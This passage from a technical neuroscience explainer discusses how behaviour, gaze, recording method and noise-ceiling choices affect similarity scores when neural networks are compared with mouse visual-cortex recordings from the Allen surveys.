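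In their results, pupil size and running rose significantly between the two movie blocks but not between blocks of drifting gratings, which suggests another reason why gratings appear more stable.

Behaviour's effect on a similarity score depends on how it changes the responses. Average activity rose by about 50% over a session. Sadeh and Clopath found that the neurons most affected by pupil size were not the ones that responded most reliably to the movie. This finding fits a model in which behaviour adds its own signal to the response better than one in which it multiplies the response to the stimulus.

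The static gratings appear in random order, so each one gets a similar mix of running and resting trials. When responses are averaged over 50 presentations, running therefore adds nearly the same pattern to every row of the response matrix. This shift doesn't affect CKA, Procrustes distance or RSA with Euclidean distance, but it does affect RSA with correlation distance. For example, the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a correlation distance of 1.5. If running adds 3 to the third neuron in both, the distance falls to 0.21.

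Gaze is harder to control for. In *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026) tracked the eyes of 14 people who viewed the same photographs over several weeks. The places people looked at changed gradually. The researchers dimmed the parts of each photograph that a person had looked at the least, then gave the dimmed photographs to an image network. The network's responses drifted too, even though its weights were fixed.

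This shows that shifts in gaze *could* cause drift, but not that they do in mice, which lack the small central region of sharp vision that people point at things. A full-screen grating also looks much the same wherever the eye points, except for its phase. An eye movement of 1.5° across the stripes shifts the finest Allen grating by about half a cycle but the coarsest by only 0.03 of a cycle. If the eye's position varies between presentations, averaging the responses will blur a neuron's tuning to the phase of fine gratings. A network that receives the same image every time keeps its full sensitivity to phase, so it will score lower against the mouse.

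### Spikes and fluorescence from the same areas

Siegle and colleagues compared recording methods using 41,578 imaged neurons and 11,030 sorted units, all probably excitatory, from five of the Allen areas. They measured selectivity with lifetime sparseness, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every stimulus and 1 for one that responds to only one stimulus. Imaged neurons were more selective. The two methods' selectivity distributions for drifting gratings were 0.41 apart on average, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

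The researchers then converted the recorded spikes into simulated fluorescence and analysed it the same way as the real imaging data. The distance fell to 0.14, so the calcium signal accounts for much of the difference. It exaggerates bursts and loses many single spikes. A larger gap remained for static gratings and natural images.

Around 40% of sorted units responded reliably to all four kinds of stimulus, compared with about 10% of imaged neurons. The conversion did not explain this difference. Siegle and colleagues attribute it mainly to electrodes missing quiet cells and to spikes from neighbouring cells being assigned to the wrong unit. To match the two methods on responsiveness to drifting gratings, they had to keep only the most active 39% of imaged neurons in V1 and the most active 7% in PM. Differences in running, in the cortical layers sampled and in the mice's genetic modifications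 had little effect.

These differences can change which neurons contribute most to a score. Suppose 10 of 100 neurons respond three times as strongly as the others, with tuning curves of the same shape. Those 10 account for half of the total variance in spikes. If fluorescence grew as the square of the firing rate, they would account for 90% of the variance in fluorescence, and RSA and CKA would mostly describe those 10 neurons. A network could therefore score differently against the two recordings even if both came from the same cells. Wei and colleagues also found that spikes and fluorescence from matched populations gave different results for selectivity and decoding.

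These differences don't always obscure the population's structure. When Deitch and colleagues pooled many cells, the similarity tables for the movie were still alike across the two methods and differed between areas.

### What a noise ceiling corrects

A noise ceiling corrects for whatever differs between the two sets of trials used to calculate it. Anything that affects both sets equally lowers the score without lowering the ceiling:

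| Cause of a lower score | Ceiling from odd and even presentations | Ceiling from first and second halves |
|---|---|---|
| Random variation between trials, including brief runs | corrects it | corrects it |
| Slow change in tuning or arousal during a session | mostly misses it | largely corrects it |
| Change between days | misses it | misses it |
| Effects of the recording method | misses them | misses them |
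| Different offset or uneven preferences | misses them | misses them |

Suppose a neuron's responses correlate at 0.8 between odd and even presentations but at 0.6 between the two halves of the session. These correlations give noise ceilings of 0.94 and 0.87, so a model that correlates with the neuron at 0.5 reaches 53% of the ceiling under the odd-even split and 58% under the split by session half.

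Using other mice as the reference covers more of these causes, because two mice can differ in their preferences, their behaviour and the day of recording. It still doesn't cover the recording method if researchers recorded both mice the same way. The two Allen surveys used the same static gratings, so an analyst could score V1's electrode data against V1's imaging data with the measure used for the network. That would show how far the score can fall when only the animals and the recording method differ.
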